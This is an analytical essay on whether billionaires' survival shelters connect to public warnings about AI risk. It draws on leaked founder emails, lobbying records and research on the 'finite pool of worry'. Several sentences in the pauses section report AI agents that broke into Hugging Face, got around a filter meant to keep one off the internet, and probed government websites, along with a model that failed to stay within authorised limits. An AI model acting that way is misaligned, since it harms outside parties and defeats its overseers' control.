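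| Version | Share | Of whom | What they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, answering Osnos | "Fifty-plus per cent" | Silicon Valley billionaires | Some level of insurance, in the form of a hideaway |
| domain-b | Over 50 per cent | Silicon Valley billionaires | Some level of insurance, "like an underground bunker" |
| IMD | More than 50 per cent | Silicon Valley billionaires | Some level of insurance, "such as an underground bunker" |
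| BBC | About half | The super-wealthy | "Apocalypse insurance" |
| blue News | Up to half | Super-rich technology entrepreneurs | Precautions like Altman's and Zuckerberg's |
| Exame | More than 50 per cent | Silicon Valley billionaires | Anything from an elaborate bunker to a discreet property abroad |

All six rows go back to one man's guess, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is decent evidence that the idea was familiar among very rich people in California by 2017, but it doesn't show how many of them have bunkers.

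### What the sellers say

Most of the other numbers come from companies that sell shelters, and Exame gives some of their prices. Oppidum, a Czech firm, offers an entry-level model called the Futurist from €7.5 million, and a $40 million version with a decompression chamber and a vault for art. Vivos, an American company, runs a site in South Dakota with 575 bunkers, each for 10 to 24 people. Another American company, SAFE, announced an underground club for 625 members with a budget of $300 million, or $480,000 a member.

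A price list shows what a company hopes to sell. Exame also cites a market-research firm that valued the world market for underground bunkers at $3.07 billion in 2022, and says manufacturers have reported increases in demand of up to 1,000 per cent. A company whose enquiries rose from two a week to twenty-two could report a 1,000 per cent increase without having sold anything.

Ron Hubbard, who runs Atlas Survival Shelters in the United States, is a frequent source of such claims. According to posts embedded in the Bulgarian Vesti.bg article *Оцеляването на най-богатите*, he said that enquiries rose tenfold after the American and Israeli war with Iran began in 2026, and that two senior members of Donald Trump's cabinet were clients. In November he attributed a rise in sales after the midterm elections to conservatives like him feeling they had lost their country. He may be telling the truth,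 but these stories also give his business free advertising.

Hubbard says his sales follow wars and elections. If that's true, people who buy shelters may be worried mainly about something other than AI. But he sells to anybody who can pay, and the worries of a conservative in Texas are poor evidence of what the head of an AI company fears.

But an estate agent who sells luxury property in New Zealand told CNN that none of his clients say they're preparing for the end of the world, according to NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan*. Hoffman told Osnos that saying you are buying a house in New Zealand is "kind of a wink, wink, say no more". Clients who wanted a refuge would not mention it, and neither would clients who just liked the scenery, so their silence doesn't help us tell which they are.

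### Which disasters they name

Only a few of these people have named a disaster they fear, and Altman named three. Osnos reported that the fears varied, but that many people worried about a backlash against Silicon Valley as AI took a growing share of jobs. Hoffman had heard this "from a bunch of people". So in January 2017 Osnos's article, which did much to make elite shelters famous, was already connecting them with fears that AI would cause unemployment and revolt.

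Other accounts from the time left AI out. When Osnos discussed his reporting on the American public radio show Fresh Air, in *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, the presenter Terry Gross opened with a list of survivalists' fears that included politics, the economy, the environment, water shortages, dirty bombs and nuclear war. Douglas Rushkoff's more recent examples in The Independent don't include AI either.

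Most of the people on record seem to be preparing for a general breakdown rather than for one event. That makes practical sense, because remote land, a generator and stored food would be useful after a pandemic, a war or a riot. An owner may therefore not expect any particular disaster.

### What a shelter costs a billionaire

Hundreds of millions of dollars is a small share of Zuckerberg's wealth, so spending that much on a refuge doesn't necessarily mean he thinks disaster is likely. People often make that inference, and treat the expense of these refuges as a sign that the owners know something.

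blue News gives an estimated cost of $270 million for the Kauai estate. Suppose its owner has $200 billion, which is a deliberately round figure but about the right size for Zuckerberg's fortune in recent years. The whole estate then costs him 0.135 per cent of his wealth. For a household with $400,000 in savings and property, the same share would be $540. If that household pays $2,000 a year to insure its home, the insurance takes 0.5 per cent of its wealth every year, or nearly four times as much as Zuckerberg's estate cost him once. Thiel's house in Buenos Aires would cost a man with $20 billion only 0.06 per cent, the equivalent of $240.

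The comparison is unfair to Zuckerberg in one respect, because an insurance premium is gone at the end of the year, while he can enjoy his large estate in Hawaii and sell it. The shelter is only part of the cost, and he would presumably have wanted a home even without it.

We can also estimate how likely a disaster would have to be for a shelter to be worth buying. If $C$ is the cost of the shelter, $V$ is what the owner would pay for one if he knew the disaster was coming, and $p$ is the chance that he will ever need it, then it is worth buying when

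$$p > \frac{C}{V}$$

A man with $200 billion might give half of it to save himself and his family, so $V$ is $100 billion. Even if the shelter accounts for the full $270 million, it is worth buying when the chance of needing it is above 0.27 per cent. If the shelter accounts for a tenth of the cost, the threshold drops to 0.027 per cent, or about 1 in 3,700. These thresholds assume that the shelter works. If it had only an even chance of working, they would double but stay below 1 per cent.

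A very rich person can therefore buy a bunker while thinking that he will almost certainly never use it. Altman's email describes this small chance as a "tiny amount of tail risk". The purchase doesn't show that he has private information or that he takes the danger lightly. It is very weak evidence of what he expects, because almost any estimate of the risk above zero would justify it.

### Walls, contracts and permits

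Some of the preparations have been concealed. A six-foot wall hides the Kauai site from a nearby road, and the workers' contracts forbid them to talk about it. The head of an investment firm told *The New Yorker* that he kept a helicopter fuelled and had an underground bunker with an air-filtration system, but IMD's retelling does not name him. The rich men in Rushkoff's story are also anonymous.

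The clearest case of concealment is Thiel's citizenship. He and the government that granted it knew, but voters didn't find out for years because nobody announced it. Thiel became a citizen in 2011, when hardly anybody outside a few specialist circles was discussing danger from AI, so alarm about AI can't have been what hid it.

Nondisclosure agreements are harder to interpret. Someone hiding an escape plan would want them, but so would a parent with reason to fear kidnappers, because a safe room is less safe when many workers know where its door is. These agreements keep the layout private, but they plainly failed to hide the shelter's existence, which Zuckerberg's own answer has made harder to deny.

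Official records and many public statements are evidence against secrecy. Thiel had to apply for permission at Wanaka, and the press reported the authorities' refusal. The Palo Alto permits show basements. Altman, Huffman, Liao and García Martínez spoke on the record to a national magazine. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, noted in May 2025 that there were "very public examples" of billionaires trying to protect themselves.

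Some of the reporting describes the preparations as secret but gives details about them. Abgottspon's introduction says that technology's leaders are preparing "en secret", but his article reports the floor area, price and number of bedrooms of Thiel's house in Buenos Aires, and says that it has a black metal fence for privacy. The Bulgarian article promises to reveal a secret property market, but one of its main figures, Hubbard, discussed his shelters on Megyn Kelly's talk show in December 2026.

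The owners' reasons remain largely private. Zuckerberg denies expecting doomsday, and Thiel's remarks are too vague to establish his motives. Even if every shelter were publicly known, the AI safety debate could still be a deliberate diversion if the owners were hiding what the shelters were for. But an unexplained purchase isn't evidence of a hidden purpose, because rich people don't generally publish their reasons for buying houses.

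The idea of deliberate diversion also fits poorly with who has given warnings and who has hidden preparations. Altman has warned the public about AI, and he described his own supplies years before most people had heard of him. Thiel has bought much more and hidden more, but he argues that attempts to limit AI could lead to dictatorship, according to Ziua News' *Der Spiegel* (2026). If warnings about AI were meant to draw attention away from the shelters, we might expect them to come from Thiel, who has more to hide. He could be relying on others to give them, but that would need separate evidence.

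### Hidden or publicised?

News outlets covered elite shelters well before they covered alarm about AI. SFist picked up Altman's remark in October 2016. Three months later, Osnos's article prompted more coverage, including Fox News' *Tech billionaires reportedly stock up on ‘apocalypse insurance’* (2017), so the subject reached readers of quite different politics.

Fortune (2023) repeated Altman's old list of supplies in a profile that November, when his work in AI had made him one of the best-known people in technology. In 2016 he had listed an attack by AI and a nuclear war over resources as separate disasters, but Fortune combined them into AI uprisings that throw nations into fights over scarce resources. This is the kind of confusion about what the preparations are for that Jem Bendell hinted at, though it is a single careless sentence and doesn't show a trend.

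Abgottspon (2025) made a similar connection in *Tech-Milliardäre bauen Bunker*. His headline says that billionaires are building bunkers out of fear of their own technology, but it combines two separate stories from a talk by Rushkoff, the article's source of evidence. The fear comes from Rushkoff's story of the founder who keeps his fear of AI off the internet. The bunkers come from his story about billionaires building bunkers with moats of fire to keep out attackers, where the disaster Abgottspon mentions is social collapse or civil war.

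Other articles distinguished between the dangers. In October 2025 the BBC asked whether the rich were preparing for war, the effects of climate change, or something the public didn't yet know about, and said that AI had "only added to that list". Harrison Dupré's Futurism article about the BBC story, *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, emphasised that AI was making some billionaires more paranoid than ever. *Are Silicon Valley elites bracing for AI disasters?*, in Pakistan's The News International, also lists financial crashes, political turmoil and war as reasons to prepare, and cautions that not every rich person's bunker is for doomsday.

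Exame's article of 21 September 2026 is the clearest example of AI alarm drawing attention to shelters. Its explanation begins with an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calling for slower development. It then covers Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk before turning to Thiel's land and Oppidum's prices. The warnings gave the reporter a reason to write about bunkers that week. Besides superintelligence, Exame lists war, climate disasters and popular anger at concentrated wealth as motives.

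In November 2026 the German news magazine Der Spiegel ran a cover story about the political influence of Thiel, Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman. It treated their preparations, including the shelters, as a telling detail. UA.News' *Tech Billionaires Are Shaping a New World Order* reports that the issue of 27 November called the billionaires "artificial intelligence dictators". Gil Duran, who writes The Nerd Reich and gave the magazine an interview, posted the cover a day earlier and quotes the title as "AI dictators" (Duran, 2026).

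Der Spiegel's article about AI led to coverage of Zuckerberg's basement in at least five languages within a couple of days. Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång*, a Swedish summary, put the end of the world in its headline and quoted Der Spiegel on a handful of "cowboys" preparing for the possible end of civilisation. Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису*, from a Russian tabloid, did much the same and added that AI companies model disasters such as a cyberattack that knocks out banks, power stations and water supplies at once.

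Much of what they read was old, however. The Romanian summary in Ziua News repeats Altman's supplies from 2016 and Zuckerberg's comparison of his shelter to a basement. Omni lists California Forever, a planned city that it attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen, among the billionaires' private refuges, although the city is planned to house 400,000 people, which makes it an unlikely private refuge. AI alarm has helped to publicise elite preparations, but a reporter can repeat Hoffman's guess without investigating anyone's shelter.

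These articles also can't show whether AI alarm has increased overall coverage of shelters. A search for stories about both subjects would miss, for example, an article about a billionaire's land purchase that an editor dropped to make room for another piece on superintelligence.

Counting news stories could settle much of this. A researcher would choose a fixed group of newspapers and collect every story from 2015 onwards about rich people's shelters, remote land or second passports. She would record whether each story mentions AI, which disasters it names, and whether the preparations are its main subject. She would count the Spiegel summaries as one story and divide each month's total by the number of stories the papers published that month, because the number they publish changes over time.

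She could then look at the weeks after big AI warnings, such as those of May 2023 and September 2026. If AI alarm draws attention away from the preparations, stories about them should become rarer in those weeks, and decline more than stories about a comparable subject, such as billionaires' yachts. If it draws attention to the preparations, those stories should become more common. She would have to allow for wars and pandemics, which also prompt stories about bunkers.

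A researcher could test Bendell's version by checking which disasters the stories name, but the result could easily mislead. Suppose newspapers ran 20 shelter stories in the year before the extinction statement, and 8 mentioned climate change. The next year they ran 40, of which 8 again mentioned climate change and most of the rest were about AI. The share mentioning climate change would have halved, from 40 per cent to 20, even though the number of those stories had stayed the same. To find out whether the extra AI stories had changed what readers believed about the shelters, the researcher would have to ask them.

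## Do the people who warn about AI believe it, and what do they gain?

The Silicon Canals essay claimed that the wealthiest people working on AI safety and the wealthiest people buying boltholes are almost the same group. Such an overlap would make a deliberate diversion easier to organise, but it could also arise naturally if people who fear AI take precautions. The best-known people don't fit the claim very well anyway.

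Sam Altman has both warned about AI and prepared for disaster. He signed the extinction statement of May 2023 and has described his own survival supplies. Peter Thiel has a second citizenship and a house in Argentina, but he attacks the people who want to stop AI. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that he had told a private audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science. He gave as an example Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who campaigns to halt AI development. Thiel was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's research institute, so he has evidently changed his mind.

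Mark Zuckerberg has a shelter in Hawaii. By April 2016 he had called Elon Musk's warnings about AI "hysterical", according to a reporter's email that later became part of a court record. In September 2026 he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

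Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, signed the extinction statement. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, according to The New York Times. His only known precaution is modest. He told the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025 that he had divided his savings among three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brought one down.

| Person | Known preparations | Public position |
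|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Weapons, gold, medicine and land in Big Sur (his own account in *The New Yorker*) | Signed the extinction statement |
| Peter Thiel | New Zealand citizenship and a house in Buenos Aires (Abgottspon) | Attacks people who want to stop AI (The Washington Post) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | An underground shelter, which he compares to a basement (BBC) | Doubts that the industry needs to slow down (ETV Bharat) |
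| Geoffrey Hinton | No known shelter; savings in three banks (The Diary of a CEO) | Signed the statement; left Google to speak freely (The New York Times) |
| Yoshua Bengio | None known | Signed the extinction statement |

Five famous men are not a representative sample. Reporters look harder at a billionaire's building permits than at a professor's, and Hinton and Bengio couldn't afford an estate on Kauai. Other people are hard to classify. Ilya Sutskever, for example, signed the statement and reportedly proposed a bunker, but nobody is known to have built it.

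Even if many of the billionaires who warn about AI have refuges, that might mean little. If, as Reid Hoffman guesses, at least half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some kind of refuge, then at least half of those who warn about AI would probably have one even if the two things were unrelated. A researcher would have to check whether they have refuges more often than equally rich people who don't warn, and Silicon Canals doesn't make that comparison.

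### Emails from the founders

Someone who uses fear of AI as a cover would probably talk about it differently in private. We can check this for a few people because their private messages came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded the company as a non-profit in 2015 and later accused Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its mission to enrich themselves. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to reject his claims, because he had filed them too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on the merits, so the verdict isn't evidence of who was honest.

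In a May 2015 message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman told Musk that June that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

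These emails are weaker evidence of Altman's beliefs than they seem. Musk was already well known for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his money, so someone in Altman's position would have sounded worried whatever he believed.

Musk had less reason to pretend, and he expressed much the same fear in private, to several people, over eight years. In November 2015 he told Altman that if he really thought AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". The next April he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer, adding that he hoped he wasn't "paving the road to hell with good intentions". *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a private text message from 2023 in which he wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

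The best evidence of sincerity is an email that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, in September 2017, at the risk of losing his funding. They were negotiating with him over a new for-profit company, and they told him that his proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding them unless they made a firm commitment to stay. At the trial, Altman testified that his co-founders had once asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk had suggested passing it to his children (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

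OpenAI's founders worried less about a machine killing everyone than about the wrong person controlling it. They feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then each other. In 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him there was little chance of a good future unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* treats the struggle over who would control AGI as the central issue in the dispute. The founders' fear resembles the concern of critics such as Meredith Whittaker about concentrated power, except that each founder thought the danger lay in somebody else having it.

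### What they did conceal

The same correspondence shows several cases where the founders' public statements differed from what they thought. In 2015 Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI says the non-profit received less than $45 million from him in total, and in court he put the figure at about $38 million.

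OpenAI's name was a little misleading too. Hassabis objected in January 2016 that publishing powerful AI for anyone to use was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever told his colleagues that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly for recruitment, but that they could share less as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered, "Yup." Roytburg reports that the judge quoted private notes in which Brockman considered both the commitment to the non-profit and how he might reach $1 billion.

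Altman also planned how to present a warning. In a June 2015 email, he suggested holding back a finished letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, so that he could release it as something the work had made him think about. People who distrust Altman can reasonably hold this small piece of stage management against him. But he was trying to make a call for safety rules more persuasive, and nothing in the email suggests that he wanted to draw attention away from another subject.

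In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "the moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wanted to put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, since it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. Brockman therefore knew that a company could use safety as a cover, and he accused competitors of doing so. He valued a good reputation for practical reasons, but he also apparently believed that the danger was real.

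The founders were willing to put embarrassing things in these messages, including remarks about exaggerated funding, temporary openness and personal wealth. The published messages contain no comparable admission that their warnings about AI were insincere, which is some evidence that they meant them. Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial attacking Altman's honesty, and an email in which he called safety a pretext would have helped their case.

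The record is limited because each side chose documents that would hurt the other. OpenAI, for example, published evidence that Musk had himself set up a for-profit company as its proposed successor in September 2017. Most of the correspondence also dates from well before the extinction statement, and nobody had a reason to request documents about shelters in a lawsuit about a charity. The record is decent evidence that OpenAI's founders believed what they said about AI, but it can't show that the rest of the industry was sincere.

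### What a warning can buy

The emails suggest that warnings were at least as useful for hiring as for the publicity and investment that critics usually mention. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the "whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent. OpenAI acknowledged in a draft of the announcement that it was offering less money than its rivals. When DeepMind tried to win the new recruits back, Altman told Musk that the recruits were cheerful about it, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. A company that talks convincingly about safety can hire people who care about it, sometimes for lower pay, but only while the staff believe what it says.

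OpenAI's warnings about AI evidently haven't deterred investors. Its 2018 term sheet advised them to think of their money as a donation, partly because nobody knew what role money would play once AGI existed. This was both a warning and a boast. In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. Its fast-growing revenue is a simpler explanation for that valuation than its warnings.

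Altman's financial gain is harder to determine. He told Musk in 2018 that he wasn't doing this for the money and didn't plan to take shares. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, Bloomberg reported.

Musk has the more obvious conflict of interest. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, and the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. A pause would have given him time to catch up. The judge in his lawsuit told the lawyers that he was building a company in the field he considered so dangerous (AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026)). He feared AI long before he founded xAI, so he can't have invented the fear to help the company, but he may well have found it convenient.

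People who warn about a technology can also gain influence over the rules for it. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed documents in which the company argued that Europe shouldn't treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with stricter duties. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks, saying the federal government should make such rules. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman was among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules.

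OpenAI did call for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. By then a senator was investigating the company over the Hugging Face attack. A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose most proposed regulation, but after a few years of such opposition the public has good reason to judge it by its lobbying.

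Anthropic has behaved differently. It first asked for changes that weakened the California bill, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. That donation is hard to see as an attempt to avoid regulation, although rules that Anthropic already meets would burden its competitors more.

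### Who pays for AI safety

Much of the money for AI-safety research and advocacy comes from a few rich donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part, so both men have funded warnings about AI and invested in a company that builds it.

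The people involved are closely connected. When Altman planned OpenAI's governance in 2015, he proposed Moskovitz as one of five people who would decide how to use its technology for the good of the world. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy at the time, was "irked" by OpenAI's plan for a for-profit company and might have offered more money if OpenAI dropped it, according to a message from Zilis. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, as The Verge notes.

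In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network was shifting attention from present harms to apocalyptic risks, and that licensing rules would favour the leading companies. In December Politico reported that RAND, a policy institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

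These findings are serious because voters would want to know that a billionaire with shares in an AI company had indirectly paid for a senator's adviser, even if the adviser was expert and honest. But the influence was legal and fairly easy to trace, since foundations publish their grants, and RAND's involvement didn't keep present harms out of the executive order.

The latent-function version of the claim holds only if a donor supports talk of AI danger partly because it spares him awkward questions about his refuge. Moskovitz and Tallinn do not feature in the well-known stories about elite shelters. Thiel does, but he turned against the cause. The donations could still be steering attention, and Politico's critics plausibly explained how the donors might gain through their investments, but nobody has shown that the donors benefit from the public thinking less about bunkers.

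### Pauses and promises

An act is some evidence of a person's beliefs if it requires a sacrifice that someone without those beliefs wouldn't make. Executives give up almost nothing by signing a statement. Turning down revenue is a larger sacrifice, and several AI companies did some of this in 2026.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September, after an agent got around a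 filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the most expensive of these decisions, because OpenAI had a product nearly ready to sell while competitors were still selling theirs.

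This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies think the danger is invented. But ordinary caution would explain most of it. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company, and releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would invite lawsuits. A firm with no concern about human extinction might also have withdrawn the product, as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. The August pause was also short, and GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days after the large training run resumed.

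Some employees have sacrificed more, relative to what they had. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, so he gave up money to warn people. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

Anthropic's broken promise is evidence on the other side. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company thus exempted itself when rivals are close behind, which is when a pause would hurt its position. The reasoning is respectable, since stopping alone might give the lead to someone less careful. But Altman made nearly the same argument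 in his first email about Google, and any company in a race can keep making it until the race ends.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is almost no evidence of what its signatories believe. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. Meta and Anthropic both signed, although Meta's chief had just played down the need for a slowdown and Anthropic's chief had just published an essay calling for one, so their signatures don't show which of them is worried.

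### Sincere and self-interested

A critic can accept the evidence of sincerity and still object that people often believe what suits them. Carissa Véliz and Gary Marcus both allow that executives may have mixed motives. Sutskever and Brockman made the same criticism of themselves in the 2017 email, admitting that they had let the prospect of a financial return "drive our decisions" and had nearly ignored the question of who would control AGI.

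The reply is correct, and it needn't involve much self-deception. Suppose 100 talented people come to fear AI. Ninety decide that nobody should build it, and they become professors, campaigners or doctors. The other ten decide that careful people like themselves should build it first, and they start companies. Ten years later, every frightened executive a journalist interviews will be building what he fears, and each may be honest. Investors and recruits then reward the most persuasive of these executives, which gives their outlook more money and a larger audience.

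Investors and employees reward AI companies for warning about AI, which is the kind of feedback mechanism a latent function requires. This could help explain why alarm is so prominent in an industry that keeps accelerating. But the reward would be the same if no executive had prepared for disaster. It therefore supports the critics who think AI alarm serves AI companies, but not the claim that the alarm protects elite preparations.

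The idea that the warnings are insincere fits badly with the private record of OpenAI's founders, and is even less plausible for Hinton or Coxon. Sincere warnings could still be a deliberate diversion, because a person could use them to keep people from asking about his shelter, just as tobacco companies drew attention to real diseases. Altman's handling of the regulation letter shows that he thought about timing and presentation. To establish diversion, someone would need evidence that he, or anyone else, did the same to draw attention away from shelters.

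The side-effect version survives intact, because it never depended on anybody's motives.

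## Does worry about AI reduce attention to other dangers?

If talk about AI safety draws attention away from other dangers as a side effect, some measure of that attention should fall when the talk increases. Attention includes at least three things that can change independently: public concern, press coverage, and the time and money that legislators and donors spend. People can keep worrying about floods when newspapers hardly mention them, and a parliament can pass a flood law that few people read about.

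AI most plausibly crowds out other dangers in the press, because a front page has room for only a few stories. In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that newspapers, legislatures and foundations all have a limited "carrying capacity" for social problems. The problems compete for column inches, hearings and grants, so one can lose attention without becoming less serious.

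In a 2023 Noema essay, sceptics applied similar reasoning to AI. They thought making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They argued that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing.

News about one danger does seem to reduce attention to others. Searches for "climate change" soared in September 2019, within days of Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports that searches on environmental issues had fallen to new lows by the summer of 2020, with the pandemic filling the news. But searches measure curiosity, and people who have worried about the climate for years have little reason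 to look it up.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that when people become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. She developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It later seemed to fit the 2008 recession, after which more people doubted that climate change was real or serious. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes research in which Argentine farmers who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics.

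In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) use the hypothesis to argue that fear of AI takes attention away from climate change. They compare a superintelligence to a Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public sympathy than an endangered mole-rat. Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, makes a gripping story, whereas climate change lacks what they call charisma. They suspect that some of the recent worry about AI has risen for reasons other than new evidence, such as a good film.

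This is the closest that academic work comes to the climate version of the side-effect claim, and Agar and Vilaça don't accuse anybody of arranging the distraction. But they offer no data. To show that people worry too much about a hostile superintelligence, they would also need to estimate how likely one is, and they don't. They support a limit on worry by quoting a sentence from Weber about "the amount of attention available to anyone", but attention and worry turn out to behave differently.

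### Climate concern during the pandemic

Covid-19 gave researchers an unusually good test, because a huge new worry arrived suddenly and almost everywhere. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in Britain in April 2019, then put the same questions to 1,858 of them in June 2020, three months into lockdown.

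Concern about the climate had barely moved. Only one of four questions about how serious climate change was, the one about "you and your family", showed a reliable drop, of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose Covid.

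The topics people discussed did change. The share of British tweets with a location attached that contained the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. Tweets about Covid made up only about 1.5 per cent of all these tweets, too few to have caused the fall just by adding to the total. One unusually high month in 2019 doesn't explain it either, because the lowest monthly share before the pandemic was higher than the highest during it.

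In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to Covid and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

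Other results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek's review includes a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise across several other European countries. In one large European experiment, mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, but a German experiment found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, also calls the evidence mixed.

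Worry may spread from one danger to others, which would help explain why it doesn't simply shift between them. The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that experiencing one man-made risk makes people more alert to others. Trauma psychologists suggest that a disaster can shatter someone's belief that the world is basically safe, making many threats seem more real. In an early presentation of the pandemic research, Sisco (2020) summarized the finding as "worry begets worry". People's sense that Covid and climate change were related explained only part of this finding.

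Błaszczyk and Dyczek compare these two mechanisms in Ukraine, where the competing worry is an ongoing war. In autumn 2023, more than half of the 2,014 people they surveyed said the war had changed their lives completely, but 49 per cent were still rather or very worried that they would suffer from extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. The war clearly hadn't used up their capacity for worry, but without a comparable survey from before the invasion, the figure can't show whether the war raised or lowered their concern about extreme weather.

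This evidence makes it unlikely that warnings about AI have made people care less about the climate. Even a pandemic that confined people to their homes didn't have that effect, so a statement signed by computer scientists probably didn't either.

The research is less reassuring about elite shelters. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which would explain why concern about it held up even when they stopped tweeting about it. Hardly anyone has a long-standing worry about billionaires' shelters. People think about them when a reporter writes about them, so concern about shelters depends on attention, which does seem to be limited.

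### Five headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested the distraction argument in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterwards.

In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

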